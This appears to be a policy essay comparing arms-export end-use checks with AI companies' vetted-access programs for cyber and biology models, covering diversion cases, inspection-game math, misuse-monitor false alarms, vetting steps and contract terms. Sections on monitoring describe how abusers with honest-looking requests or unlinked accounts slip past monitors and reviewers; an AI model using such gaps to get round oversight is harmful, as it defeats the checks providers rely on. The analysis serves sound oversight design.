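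In June 2019, forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognized government captured a base south of Tripoli from the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. They found four American Javelin anti-tank missiles there and showed them to journalists. After *The New York Times* reported the discovery, American officials worked to trace the missiles, and in July the French defense ministry acknowledged that France had bought them from the United States. The ministry said that the missiles were there to protect a French intelligence team, that they were damaged and awaiting destruction, and that France had never meant to give them to any Libyan force.

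Outsiders can't easily test that explanation. Even if it is entirely true, France took the missiles into a civil war and lost control of them, and they ended up at a base held by a force the United States had not approved. This happened even though France is a NATO ally with a professional army and American officials are supposed to count Javelins every year. A government can pass the annual count and fly a missile to another continent the next week.

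Exported weapons can be diverted without leaving the country that bought them. Between 2006 and 2009, the German manufacturer Heckler & Koch sent thousands of G36 assault rifles to Mexico. Germany had approved the sales on the understanding that the rifles would not go to four Mexican states where it had human rights concerns: Chiapas, Chihuahua, Guerrero and Jalisco. More than 4,000 went to those states anyway. Jürgen Grässlin, a German peace activist with information from inside the company, filed a criminal complaint in 2010. In 2014, police in Iguala, a city in Guerrero, took part in the abduction of 43 students, and investigators found that the local force had G36 rifles.

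In 2019 a court in Stuttgart convicted two former Heckler & Koch employees over rifle exports to Mexico that had relied on false end-user certificates. It gave them suspended sentences and ordered the company to pay about €3.7 million. Border checks could not have caught this diversion, because a Mexican authority imported the rifles legally and then distributed them to police within Mexico. Germany's current rule requiring consent for transfers within a buyer's country addresses the same problem.

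As with the servers, some of the alleged or proven wrongdoing in Mexico's case was on the seller's side. Export licensing relies on sellers to help identify bad buyers, but sales staff are unreliable when identifying one would lose them a large order.

These three discoveries came from a photograph, a captured base and an insider's information, not from scheduled inspections. Switzerland and Germany were not yet inspecting exported weapons when theirs were diverted, so only the Javelin case counts directly against an inspection program. The cases also don't show how often buyers pass weapons on. Journalists and activists found these weapons partly because the weapons were distinctive and had appeared in places that were getting a lot of attention. A quiet transfer of ordinary ammunition between two army units would probably never make the news.

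### Violations that nobody followed up

A program can also learn of a violation and do very little, as GAO's 2025 audit documents. The State Department can add its investigation findings to DSCA's tracker of possible violations. In February 2025 the tracker held 158 incidents, most of them reported since 2019. For 76 of the 158, GAO found no information about the status or findings of the State Department's investigation.

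| Incidents in the tracker | Some information on status or findings | No such information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Closed | 62 | 43 | 105 |
| Total | 82 | 76 | 158 |

The tracker had some information on 62 of the 105 closed cases, but for 30 of those it did not clearly show what the State Department had found, such as whether a violation had occurred. At most 32 closed cases therefore had a clear finding on file. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier.

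The tracker makes the State Department's work look somewhat worse than it was, because in two cases the department had confirmed a violation and had not entered it. But officials had no better record. They told GAO that they searched old emails for information, which could be lost when a colleague left. When asked about a 2020 report that someone had transferred an American military vehicle to a terrorist organization, the official responsible could not remember it, although the case was still open.

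Unclear responsibility was part of the trouble. The office that investigates these incidents took on the job in about 2019, but as of September 2025 the State Department's manual still did not assign this work to any office. The investigating office also had no guidance on what steps an investigation should include or how long it should take.

Some incidents reached the investigators late, and others may not have reached them at all. Pentagon rules require embassy officials to report every possible violation immediately. In four countries, these officials told GAO that they might work with the partner to fix a security problem, such as a storage door with the wrong kind of lock, before reporting it. That seems reasonable for a lock, but a Pentagon official also said that staff might not report poorly secured night-vision devices because doing so could disrupt relations with the host country.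 These staff also have to work with the host's forces, so an unwelcome report makes the rest of their job harder.

The State Department learned of 17 incidents more than a month after DSCA did. In one case, military officials and DSCA spent so long gathering facts that they did not notify the department until more than a year after the problem was first identified.

Inspectors also weren't told the findings. Officials in one embassy office had heard nothing more about the incidents they reported, so they assumed that the State Department had found no violations. Under Pentagon rules, such offices are supposed to take precautions against repeat violations, but that is difficult when staff don't know a violation occurred.

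GAO selected 12 incidents involving 12 foreign partners and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those partners while the incidents were under investigation. GAO chose the 12 to illustrate different kinds of incident, so they do not represent the whole tracker. An open investigation also does not prove wrongdoing, and a government might reasonably sell aircraft to an ally suspected of a minor loss, such as some missing goggles.

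The State Department's missing records are harder to excuse. For 10 of the 12 incidents, it could not give GAO any record of its findings or actions. Embassy officials must assess whether a buyer can protect sensitive technology and will use it as intended, and without those records they had little chance of learning from the incidents. In another example, a partner may have tampered with an American weapon in November 2023. The investigation was still unfinished in February 2025, when the US government was considering giving the same partner more weapons of a similar kind.

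Since 2019, the State Department has reported only three of these incidents to Congress. Officials mentioned one, which involved poor security, in an informal briefing. They submitted written reports on the other two, which involved vehicles that a hostile armed group was operating in the same country. The department judged none of the three violations "substantial", so no government risked losing its eligibility for American arms.

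The law requires a prompt report to Congress when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but State Department officials told GAO that they typically did not consider reporting until they had confirmed a violation. An investigation that is never finished therefore produces no report. The law also requires a report on any confirmed unauthorized transfer, substantial or not, and officials could not say whether they had told Congress about five apparent unauthorized transfers in the tracker.

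The State Department agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations and said it would take steps to carry them out. The recommendations include defining which incidents embassies must report, setting deadlines for investigations, recording the findings and sharing them with the Pentagon. These are basic office procedures, and their absence is probably the easiest of the five failures to fix. But better records would not remove the diplomatic reasons for not pursuing a case.

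Investigations have sometimes led to penalties. After confirming one unauthorized transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the partner and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. Switzerland froze licenses for the Emirates within days of the newspaper photograph, and Commerce stopped shipments to Company-1 months before anyone was charged. In each case, the recipient still wanted something from the supplier, which could withhold it without first recovering the items already transferred.

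## How much misuse can spot checks or full logs detect?

We can't tell from the known cases how many others stayed hidden, but we can calculate how much a checking program could find at best. In an illustrative case, roughly the size of the State Department's program, an exporting government issues 20,000 licenses a year, each for one shipment, and checks 350 shipments at random. Buyers divert 1 percent of the shipments, or 200.

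### What 350 random checks can find

If an exporter randomly checks 350 of 20,000 shipments, and 1 percent of all shipments are diverted, each check has a 99 percent chance of picking a shipment that wasn't diverted. The chance that all 350 do so is 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 3 percent, so the exporter has about a 97 percent chance of checking at least one diverted shipment. But any particular diverted shipment has only a 1.75 percent chance (350 in 20,000) of being checked.

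Both figures are right because the exporter needs to check only one of the 200 diverted shipments to learn that diversion happens, and on average it will check three or four. The 97 percent depends on the number of checks and the rate of diversion, and hardly at all on the number of licenses. With 200,000 licenses, the same diversion rate and the same 350 checks, it would still be 97 percent, but each diverter's risk would fall to 0.175 percent. So a government can use a few hundred checks to find out whether it has a diversion problem, but they give any one buyer little reason to worry.

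Buyers who divert repeatedly are more likely to face a check. If a buyer diverts 40 shipments, the exporter has about an even chance of checking at least one of them.

A clean record is only limited evidence that buyers are complying. If buyers diverted 170 of the 20,000 shipments, 350 random checks would miss them all about one year in 20. Germany's first nine inspections were all clean, but if 28 percent of buyers were in violation, nine inspections would still all be clean about one time in 20, even if the buyers were chosen at random and the inspectors never made mistakes.

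### Checks that miss what is there

The 1.75 percent risk of being caught assumes that a check always recognizes a diversion. If a check recognizes one only with probability *s*, the risk is 1.75 percent times *s*, or 0.875 percent when inspectors recognize half of the diversions they check. A good decoy, such as the replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, brings *s* close to zero, so extra visits to the same warehouse barely raise the risk.

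The quality of real checks depends on who does them. GAO found that the Commerce Department had no export control officers covering most of Africa and the Americas, and sometimes asked trade-promotion staff or diplomats to check firearms buyers as a favor. These staff generally had no experience investigating crimes. A trade officer might also introduce an American company to a foreign gun distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. A bad result could then restrict the exports the officer had helped arrange.

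Advance notice also lowers *s* because it gives the buyer time to prepare. Commerce specialists notify foreign governments, companies or both before a check, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026).

### How large a penalty has to be

A buyer who weighs the risks will stay honest if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

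where *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* is the loss if caught and *G* is the gain if not. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms-control verification. At a *p* of 1.75 percent, the loss must be more than about 56 times the gain.

| Chance that a check recognizes a diversion | Risk to one diverter | Chance of finding at least one diversion | Loss needed to deter |
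|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.75% | 97% | 56 times the gain |
| 50% | 0.875% | 83% | 113 times the gain |
| 10% | 0.175% | 30% | 570 times the gain |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | No loss is enough |

Some buyers could plausibly lose 56 times what they would gain. A government that depends on the exporter for fighter jets and spare parts could lose far more than it would earn by passing on a crate of grenades. A front company set up for a single order has little to lose beyond that order, unless prosecutors can reach its owners. If a buyer would lose only ten times the gain, the exporter would need more than 1,800 perfect checks a year, about five times as many as it makes.

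The condition assumes that the buyer knows the odds and chooses deliberately. A buyer who overestimates the risk may behave well even under a weak program. Penalties can't deter a theft that the buyer doesn't know about, but they may persuade the buyer to guard the stock better.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

A buyer can adapt to the inspector's habits, so planning spot checks is a problem for game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, modeled an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events. He also warned that the inspected party may tamper with the pool the inspector samples from. For example, an exporter that samples its license records will never select a shipment that a smuggler sent without a license.

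In a simple version of Dresher's game, an inspector can visit a depot only once in two years. The depot's commander wants to sell one batch of missiles and will know whether the inspector came in the first year. If the inspector always visits in the same year, the commander will sell in the other, so the inspector has to choose the year at random.

Tossing a coin is better than a fixed schedule, but it isn't the best plan. If the commander waits, half the time the inspector will use the only visit in the first year, leaving him free to sell in the second. Suppose he would lose as much by being caught as he would gain from an undetected sale. The general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) then has the inspector visit in the first year with a probability of one third and otherwise in the second. Whether the commander sells at once or waits, his expected gain is one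 third of what an undetected sale would earn, compared with half under the coin toss and all of it under a fixed schedule.

The inspector can do better still by announcing the odds of inspection while keeping the outcome secret. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, because the inspector commits to a strategy first and the other side responds. In von Stengel's version, which builds on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s, the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds to decide whether to inspect in each period. The inspected party then obeys the rules while inspections remain and starts violating them once it knows none are left. An exporter with an annual quota of visits should therefore not let buyers know when it has used the last one.

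Commitment also matters because inspections look like a waste of money when everyone obeys the rules. In one of Avenhaus's models, inspections sometimes produce false alarms, which harm both sides. If nobody cheats, the inspector finds only false alarms and is tempted to stop inspecting, which makes cheating worthwhile again.

Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In his model, the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, so a fine of 20 times the fare calls for checking one passenger in 20. The city's actual figures came close to this rule, yet in 1997 its treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before the checks began. If so, the people most likely to cheat were checked less often than the average passenger.

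### Why suspicious cases do not reveal the overall rate

Real programs mostly don't choose what to check at random. Jensen notes in a commentary for exporters that Blue Lantern targets the riskiest transactions. This is a sensible way to catch diverters, but it makes the results a poor guide to how common diversion is.

Suppose the imaginary exporter's watch list marks 1,000 of the 20,000 shipments as suspicious, and buyers divert 100 of those. If the exporter makes all 350 checks within this group, it will find about 35 diversions, ten times as many as random checks would, and report a failure rate of 10 percent. But it will learn nothing about the other 19,000 shipments. It would report the same 10 percent whether buyers diverted none of those, making the overall rate 0.5 percent, or 900 of them, making it 5 percent.

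Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The Commerce inspector general's audit covers 676 checks that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. The share rated unfavorable rose from about 1 percent in fiscal 2022 (2 of 174) to 7 percent in fiscal 2023 (36 of 502). Diversion may have increased, or the specialists who chose the checks may have become better at finding it. The auditors found that one specialist searched transactions up to 12 months old while another went back as far as five years, and that the specialists kept no records supporting their choice of shipments. Another 94 of the 676 checks ended as "unverified", and counting them raises the share that failed to clear the buyer from 6 percent to 20 percent.

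Tax authorities have the same difficulty. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019), a study of Italian value-added tax, explains that auditors choose firms for reasons likely to be related to how much the firms hide, which can invalidate conclusions about all taxpayers. Statisticians could correct for this if they knew each firm's chance of selection, but the criteria are confidential. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US Internal Revenue Service runs some audits to collect unpaid tax and others, on a representative sample, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It leaves the results of the first kind out of the estimate.

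An exporter could copy this by making 300 targeted checks and 50 random ones each year. Fifty random checks are too few to estimate the diversion rate well in a single year, since at a rate of 1 percent they would find nothing about 60 percent of the time. If the rate stayed roughly stable, the exporter could combine the results from seven years, for a total of 350 random checks. Buyers who have learned how to stay off the watch list would also still face some risk of being checked.

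### When the provider can examine everything

A company that hosts its own AI model can have software examine every request, so no abuse goes undetected merely because a spot check skipped it. Abuse is still hard to recognize among a much larger amount of honest work.

In an illustrative program with 5,000 vetted accounts, ten are abusing their access. In a given month, an automated monitor flags 90 percent of the abusers and 2 percent of the honest users, which produces nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Most alerts are false, even though the monitor is fairly accurate, because honest accounts outnumber abusive ones by 499 to 1. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor AI models, uses the same calculation to estimate how many alerts would be real at a realistic rate of misuse.

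The alerts are still useful, because a flagged account has about a 1 in 12 chance of being abusive, compared with 1 in 500 for an account picked at random. That justifies asking the user a question, but it is a poor reason to suspend a hospital's security team. If the monitor's mistakes were independent from month to month, it would flag more than a fifth of honest users at least once a year. In Avenhaus's model, punishing honest users also makes honesty worth less to them, so deterring real abuse takes a larger penalty.

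Better vetting lowers the share of alerts that are real, even though it makes the program safer. If the provider had screened out eight of the ten abusers at the start, fewer than 2 in 100 alerts would be real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for defenses against deceptive calls. When 1 percent of calls are attacks and a defense stops 90 percent of them but wrongly interrupts 1 percent of honest calls, 47.6 percent of its interventions stop real attacks. If attacks were a tenth as common, the defense could wrongly interrupt only about 0.1 percent of honest calls and still match that figure.

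For this reason, a monitor's benchmark score is a poor guide to how it will perform in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Even two monitors with the same score can behave very differently. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated test of spotting disloyal employees, two AI models both scored 0.80 on F1, a common measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but one referred three people for investigation and the other 41.

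The 2 percent error rate is probably too low for a cybersecurity program, because honest users join it to write attack code. If the monitor flagged 20 percent of them, fewer than 1 alert in 100 would point to actual misuse. The provider could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for an alert, but only up to a point. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that if some harmless activity gets the highest possible suspicion score, any threshold that flags anything will flag that activity too.

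### How further evidence changes the result

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose that, of the cases they see, reviewers confirm 90 percent of the abusers and wrongly condemn 5 percent of the honest users. That leaves about eight abusers and five honest users. The provider now catches 81 percent of abusers instead of 90, because the monitor and the reviewers each miss some. The number of reviewers often limits how many alerts the monitor can raise. A provider with time to review only 30 cases a month would have to set a higher alert threshold and would miss more abuse.

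Comparing alerts with a declared use case takes less work. If a firm has said that it tests banking websites, a request to probe a bank's login page is expected, but a request about the controls of a water plant needs an explanation. Suppose this comparison clears 80 percent of the false alarms, but also two of the nine real alerts, because some abusers stay within the work they declared. That would leave 27 alerts, seven of them real. The method depends on how narrow the declaration is, because almost any request would fit a declaration of "security research."

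Links between accounts can also help detect misuse. Suppose the 5,000 accounts form 1,000 groups of five that share a payment method or a network, and the ten abusers make up two of those groups. If the provider investigates only groups with at least two flagged accounts, it will almost certainly catch both abusive groups, including the abuser whom the monitor missed, but it will also investigate about four honest groups. This calculation is too optimistic because it treats mistakes within a group as independent, while five colleagues doing the same authorized test may all set off the monitor. The method also can't detect an abuser who keeps accounts unlinked.

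| Method | Real cases | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 accounts | 100 accounts | About 1 in 12 |
| Monitor, then human review | 8 accounts | 5 accounts | About 3 in 5 |
| Monitor, then comparison with declared use | 7 accounts | 20 accounts | About 1 in 4 |
| At least two alerts in a linked group | 2 groups | 4 groups | About 1 in 3 |

### Misuse that leaves no trace in the logs

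All of these methods work only if the abuser's requests differ from honest ones. The requests may not differ if a tester lacks permission from the target's owner, or if a user takes a harmless-looking answer and misuses it elsewhere.

The monitor then flags such an abuser 2 percent of the time, as often as it flags anyone else. The reviewers can't tell the difference either, so they condemn 5 percent of the cases they see. The abuser's chance of being caught is therefore about 0.1 percent, lower than the 1.75 percent from a random check by an inspector who recognizes every diversion. To deter this abuser, the loss would have to be about 1,000 times the gain. An abuser whom the monitor and the reviewers can recognize has an 81 percent chance of being caught, so a loss of a quarter of the gain would be enough.

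A provider may not know which kind of abuser it has. It can measure a 90 percent detection rate only on abuse that somebody has already identified, so the figure excludes abuse that nobody has recognized. Exporters have the same selection problem with their watch lists. Reviewing some unflagged accounts at random would help find abuse that the monitor misses but a person would notice, though not abuse in which the requests look entirely honest.

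The provider then needs evidence from outside its own systems, just as Switzerland needed a newspaper photograph to learn about its grenades. A company that finds attack code on its servers can give the provider a sample and a date. If the provider still has the logs, it can search for the account that received that code. This is much easier than predicting which of 5,000 accounts would misuse an answer.

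## Who gets restricted AI capabilities, and what do they agree to?

Tracing attack code to an account helps only if the provider knows who holds the account. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore vet applicants before relaxing any safeguards and set terms that resemble those of an end-user certificate.

### What the programs unlock

OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and has since renamed it Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red is for simulating attacks and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

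OpenAI's Red tier unlocks far more than its Blue tier. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, Blue removed the separate safeguard system's blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but the model itself still declined the riskiest requests. Red customers got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol completed 1.5 percent of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, with standard safeguards and 2 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent with Red. The test, which OpenAI wrote and ran itself, did not measure how much harm the answers could do. But the gap is so large that, if the worry is working attack code, approving someone for Red probably matters much more than approving them for Blue.

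OpenAI is stricter with its newest models. Blue approval does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Red approval. OpenAI says researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 flaws that were previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber*).

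OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a smaller program for biology. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on topics with both helpful and harmful applications, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

Anthropic began more narrowly, giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026. It added about 150 more in June. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, names them Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security requirements.

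Customers approved for Mythos 5.1 get the same model that Anthropic sells to everyone as Fable 5.1, but with more permissive safeguards, according to an applicant's blog post, Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic released the current version, Mythos 5.2, in November, and that month also opened it to vetted security teams in the US public sector through an Amazon cloud region for government work. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), this is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on work subject to ITAR, the American rules on military exports.

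Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Shao does not say how Google vets them or how many it has admitted.

| Program | Who can apply | Known number admitted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September 2026, including Red |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations, including government bodies | Included above |
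| OpenAI, life sciences | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | No figure |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | No figure |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | No figure |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Includes existing Glasswing members | About 200 Glasswing members in June 2026 |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Vetted life-science users | No figure |
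| Google, Fairwind | Vetted defenders | No figure |

### How the vetting works

An organization that wants Daybreak fills in a form about its identity, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use of the models. The person submitting it shows a government-issued ID. Persona, an identity-verification company, then runs a "Know Your Business" check, similar to the checks banks make on corporate customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that OpenAI then reviews the applicant's eligibility and suitability and decides whether to approve Blue, Red or both.

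OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Being a paying customer does not guarantee approval. For life-science access, OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls.

Approval takes effect only when an administrator switches on the new access for particular staff or projects. Organizations with Red must make staff log in through a single company-wide system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests from customers' software only if they come from approved network addresses.

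Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device they need to log in. OpenAI does not accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager, because the login secret must stay on a device from which nobody can copy it. Users who remove their last qualifying key can lose access and must then verify their identity again.

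Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI tells people in excluded regions that it can't approve them under its current identity and eligibility requirements, so a defender there can't get access as an individual, regardless of skill or record.

| Step | What it establishes | What it reveals about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The applicant's legal name | Very little, although a named person has more to lose |
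| Business check | That the company exists | Very little, although it may expose a crude front company |
| Employer and use case | Whether the request fits the applicant's work | Something, if the answers are true |
| Security key, company login, network list | That an approved user or firm is probably connecting | Nothing |
| Region | Where the applicant is | Nothing about that person |
| Signed statements | Who is answerable for the application | Something, because lying becomes a breach of contract |

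Most of these steps confirm who the applicant is or keep the capability in approved hands. The use-case questions address intent most directly, but they rely on the applicant's own answers. A penetration tester can describe a real job truthfully, get approved, and use the access to attack a former employer a year later.

OpenAI may also vet an organization without checking the identity document of every employee who will use the model. An employee of an approved security firm might therefore get the far more permissive Red models because a manager added them to a group, while a freelancer must show identification and buy a security key to get even Blue. The firm probably knows its employees better than OpenAI could, but OpenAI then relies on the firm's hiring and supervision.

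The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited their holders to reapply. This suggests some people had access without a sound check.

### OpenAI's terms beside an end-user certificate

An approved organization accepts a participant addendum, a set of terms that OpenAI adds to its ordinary contract. The addendum is undated and uses the program's old name, so OpenAI may have a newer version for Daybreak. The addendum's six clauses cover the basic promises in an end-user certificate and add several others.

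| Subject | OpenAI's addendum | End-user certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful statements (clause 1) | The customer warrants that its application is correct and must report material changes | The buyer states who will hold the item |
| Approved use (clauses 2 and 3) | Only legitimate, defensive and authorized security work by the customer's own staff | The buyer states the purpose |
| Transfer (clause 4) | No sharing of credentials with outsiders, and no sharing or sale of access without written consent | No passing on without consent |
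| Reporting (clause 4) | Immediate notice of known or reasonably suspected misuse | Not part of the basic promise |
| Responsibility (clause 4) | The customer answers for everything done with its credentials | Not part of the basic promise |
| Penalties (clause 5) | OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund | The exporter may refuse further deliveries |
| Indemnity (clause 6) | The customer covers third-party claims that arise from violations | Not part of the basic promise |
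| Inspection | None | Some states, such as Switzerland and Germany, add a right to inspect |

OpenAI's ordinary customer agreement already forbids sharing logins or reselling access. The addendum mainly adds the declared use, the duty to report misuse, the wider penalties and the indemnity.

The rule on responsibility lets OpenAI hold a firm responsible if someone uses its key to attack a hospital, without first finding out whether an employee or a thief made the request. The firm must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if the use violated the addendum, and the liability limits in its ordinary contract do not apply. Government bodies are exempt from this indemnity if the law forbids them to agree to it. These terms give a large bank a strong reason to guard its keys, but they will have less effect on a small company with few assets.

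Customers have a reason not to fulfill their duty to report. A customer that reports its own violation could lose access without a refund and face claims for damages, and the addendum does not promise leniency for self-reporting. Recipients of American arms have a similar reason not to report, and few of the possible violations on the Pentagon's tracker came from their own reports.

The limits on use depend heavily on authorization. OpenAI's definition of "cyber abuse" includes stealing passwords, moving through a victim's network and knocking a service offline, but the addendum exempts authorized testing that does not enable real-world harm or help others commit abuse. Whether a test is legitimate therefore depends largely on whether the target's owner agreed to it, and the addendum does not require the customer to send that agreement to OpenAI beforehand.

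OpenAI can suspend a customer on suspicion alone, while a foreign government loses its eligibility for American weapons only after a formal finding. OpenAI can therefore act faster than an arms exporter, which makes its threat of suspension more believable, but the addendum gives a customer suspended by mistake little to rely on.

Government customers can face further restrictions. Applicants approved for OpenAI's government version may use it only for defensive work that supports an approved government mission, government systems or protected infrastructure. The terms rule out offensive operations. A defense contractor may use its access to support the approved mission, but not for its own general corporate security.

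### Can the provider inspect a partner?

Neither OpenAI's addendum nor its general *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, gives the company a right to enter a customer's offices or examine the customer's records. OpenAI's data-processing terms do include an audit right, but according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contract terms, it allows customers to check how OpenAI protects their data.

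The nearest substitute is clause 5, which lets OpenAI demand more documents or assurances as a condition of continued access. If a series of requests looked suspicious, OpenAI could ask for the contract that authorized the test and cut off a firm that refused. This resembles the Commerce Department's policy of penalizing companies it cannot inspect. But the customer would choose which documents to send and could forge them, as happened with the false leases in the Super Micro case.

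Anthropic's published rules also rely heavily on partners' attestations, including about login security and permission to test. The company required the organizations that joined Glasswing in June to meet security standards before they got access, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos AI Cybersecurity Model Across 15 Countries*. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes partners in the cyber program as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. Anthropic's individual agreements with Glasswing partners might permit inspections, but its published rules, like OpenAI's, depend on promises and logs.

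Through its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which it announced in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026), Anthropic provides on-site engineers to partners that defend systems such as power grids and water networks. The engineers are there to help rather than inspect, but they might notice a shared password or an unapproved user, much as an American official on other business noticed the markings on donated vehicles. They might also be as reluctant as embassy staff to report a partner they work with every day.

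### The argument over who gets in

OpenAI wants to admit many defenders quickly. In its cybersecurity action plan, it argues that advanced cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. If attackers will soon have similar tools, a short list of approved users does little to protect anyone and wastes the time defenders have to fix their systems. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, with priority for water utilities, local governments, community banks and similar organizations (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). A week later it promised Blue access to every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States, so these bodies now need essentially only proof of identity to get it (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense for federal, state, local, and tribal*, 2026).

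Anthropic was more cautious at first. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it said it wanted to widen access further but lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse. It added that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. By October it was accepting applications from individuals for its lowest tier. Both companies now allow fairly broad access for defensive work and control attack tools more tightly.

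Much of the disagreement about how widely to grant access depends on how long the best models will stay ahead of what attackers can get elsewhere. If the lead is a few months, a dishonest user gains little from a restricted account, and honest users lose a lot by waiting. If it is several years, even one stolen account could give an attacker capabilities they could not get elsewhere. A provider could reasonably grant wider access to a model that has close competitors than to one that has none.

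Critics object that the companies now influence who succeeds in cybersecurity. Axios notes that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depend on access to models. A firm that OpenAI or Anthropic turns down may struggle against an approved rival and find it hard to show that the decision was unfair. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Withholding the names has a plausible security reason, since attackers could use a public list to choose whose logins to steal, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whom the company favors.

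Defenders outside the United States have had less access. The first Glasswing partners that CyberScoop names, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, are all American. The June expansion covered 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A small number of undisclosed Indian organizations got access too, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. But this access did not automatically carry over to later models. According to the Korean summary, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some vetted American organizations until the October changes. A foreign hospital may therefore have to wait longer than an American one for the tool that finds flaws in the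 software they both use.

Many infrastructure operators have long lacked the budget, staff and time for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that a rural water authority that gets a better scanner still has only two engineers. Some of the organizations with early access to Mythos reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. These reports are good evidence that the model finds flaws, but they don't show that anyone fixed them, and Anthropic acknowledged in October that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Giving small organizations access would therefore help only those with someone to act on the results.

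Some organizations without their own access can get help from security companies that have it. OpenAI lets approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, use its restricted models in their work for clients and build them into security products. Under the terms described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps control of the model and does not give the client access. A town that could never pass a Red application, or would not know what to do with the model, can hire a firm that has passed. The drawback is that OpenAI knows the partner well but may know much less about the client, whose permission makes the test legitimate.

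Broader access also makes monitoring harder. A provider that admits ten times as many honest defenders will get about ten times as many false alarms from the same monitor, so it needs far more reviewers or much better evidence about each alert.

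## What can a provider learn from its logs?

A provider's logs are usually its best evidence about an alert, but they cover only what passed through its servers and are useful only if kept long enough.

### One request from a vetted partner

Suppose a tester at a security firm asks Claude Mythos 5.2 to write code that gets past the login page of a bank's website. The API key sent with the request belongs to a workspace, a part of the firm's account with its own settings, so Anthropic can tell which firm is asking and what that workspace may do. If several employees share the key, Anthropic can't tell from it which of them is asking.

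Classifiers then read the request and the reply. A flag can lead Anthropic to steer the reply, stop it entirely or investigate the account.

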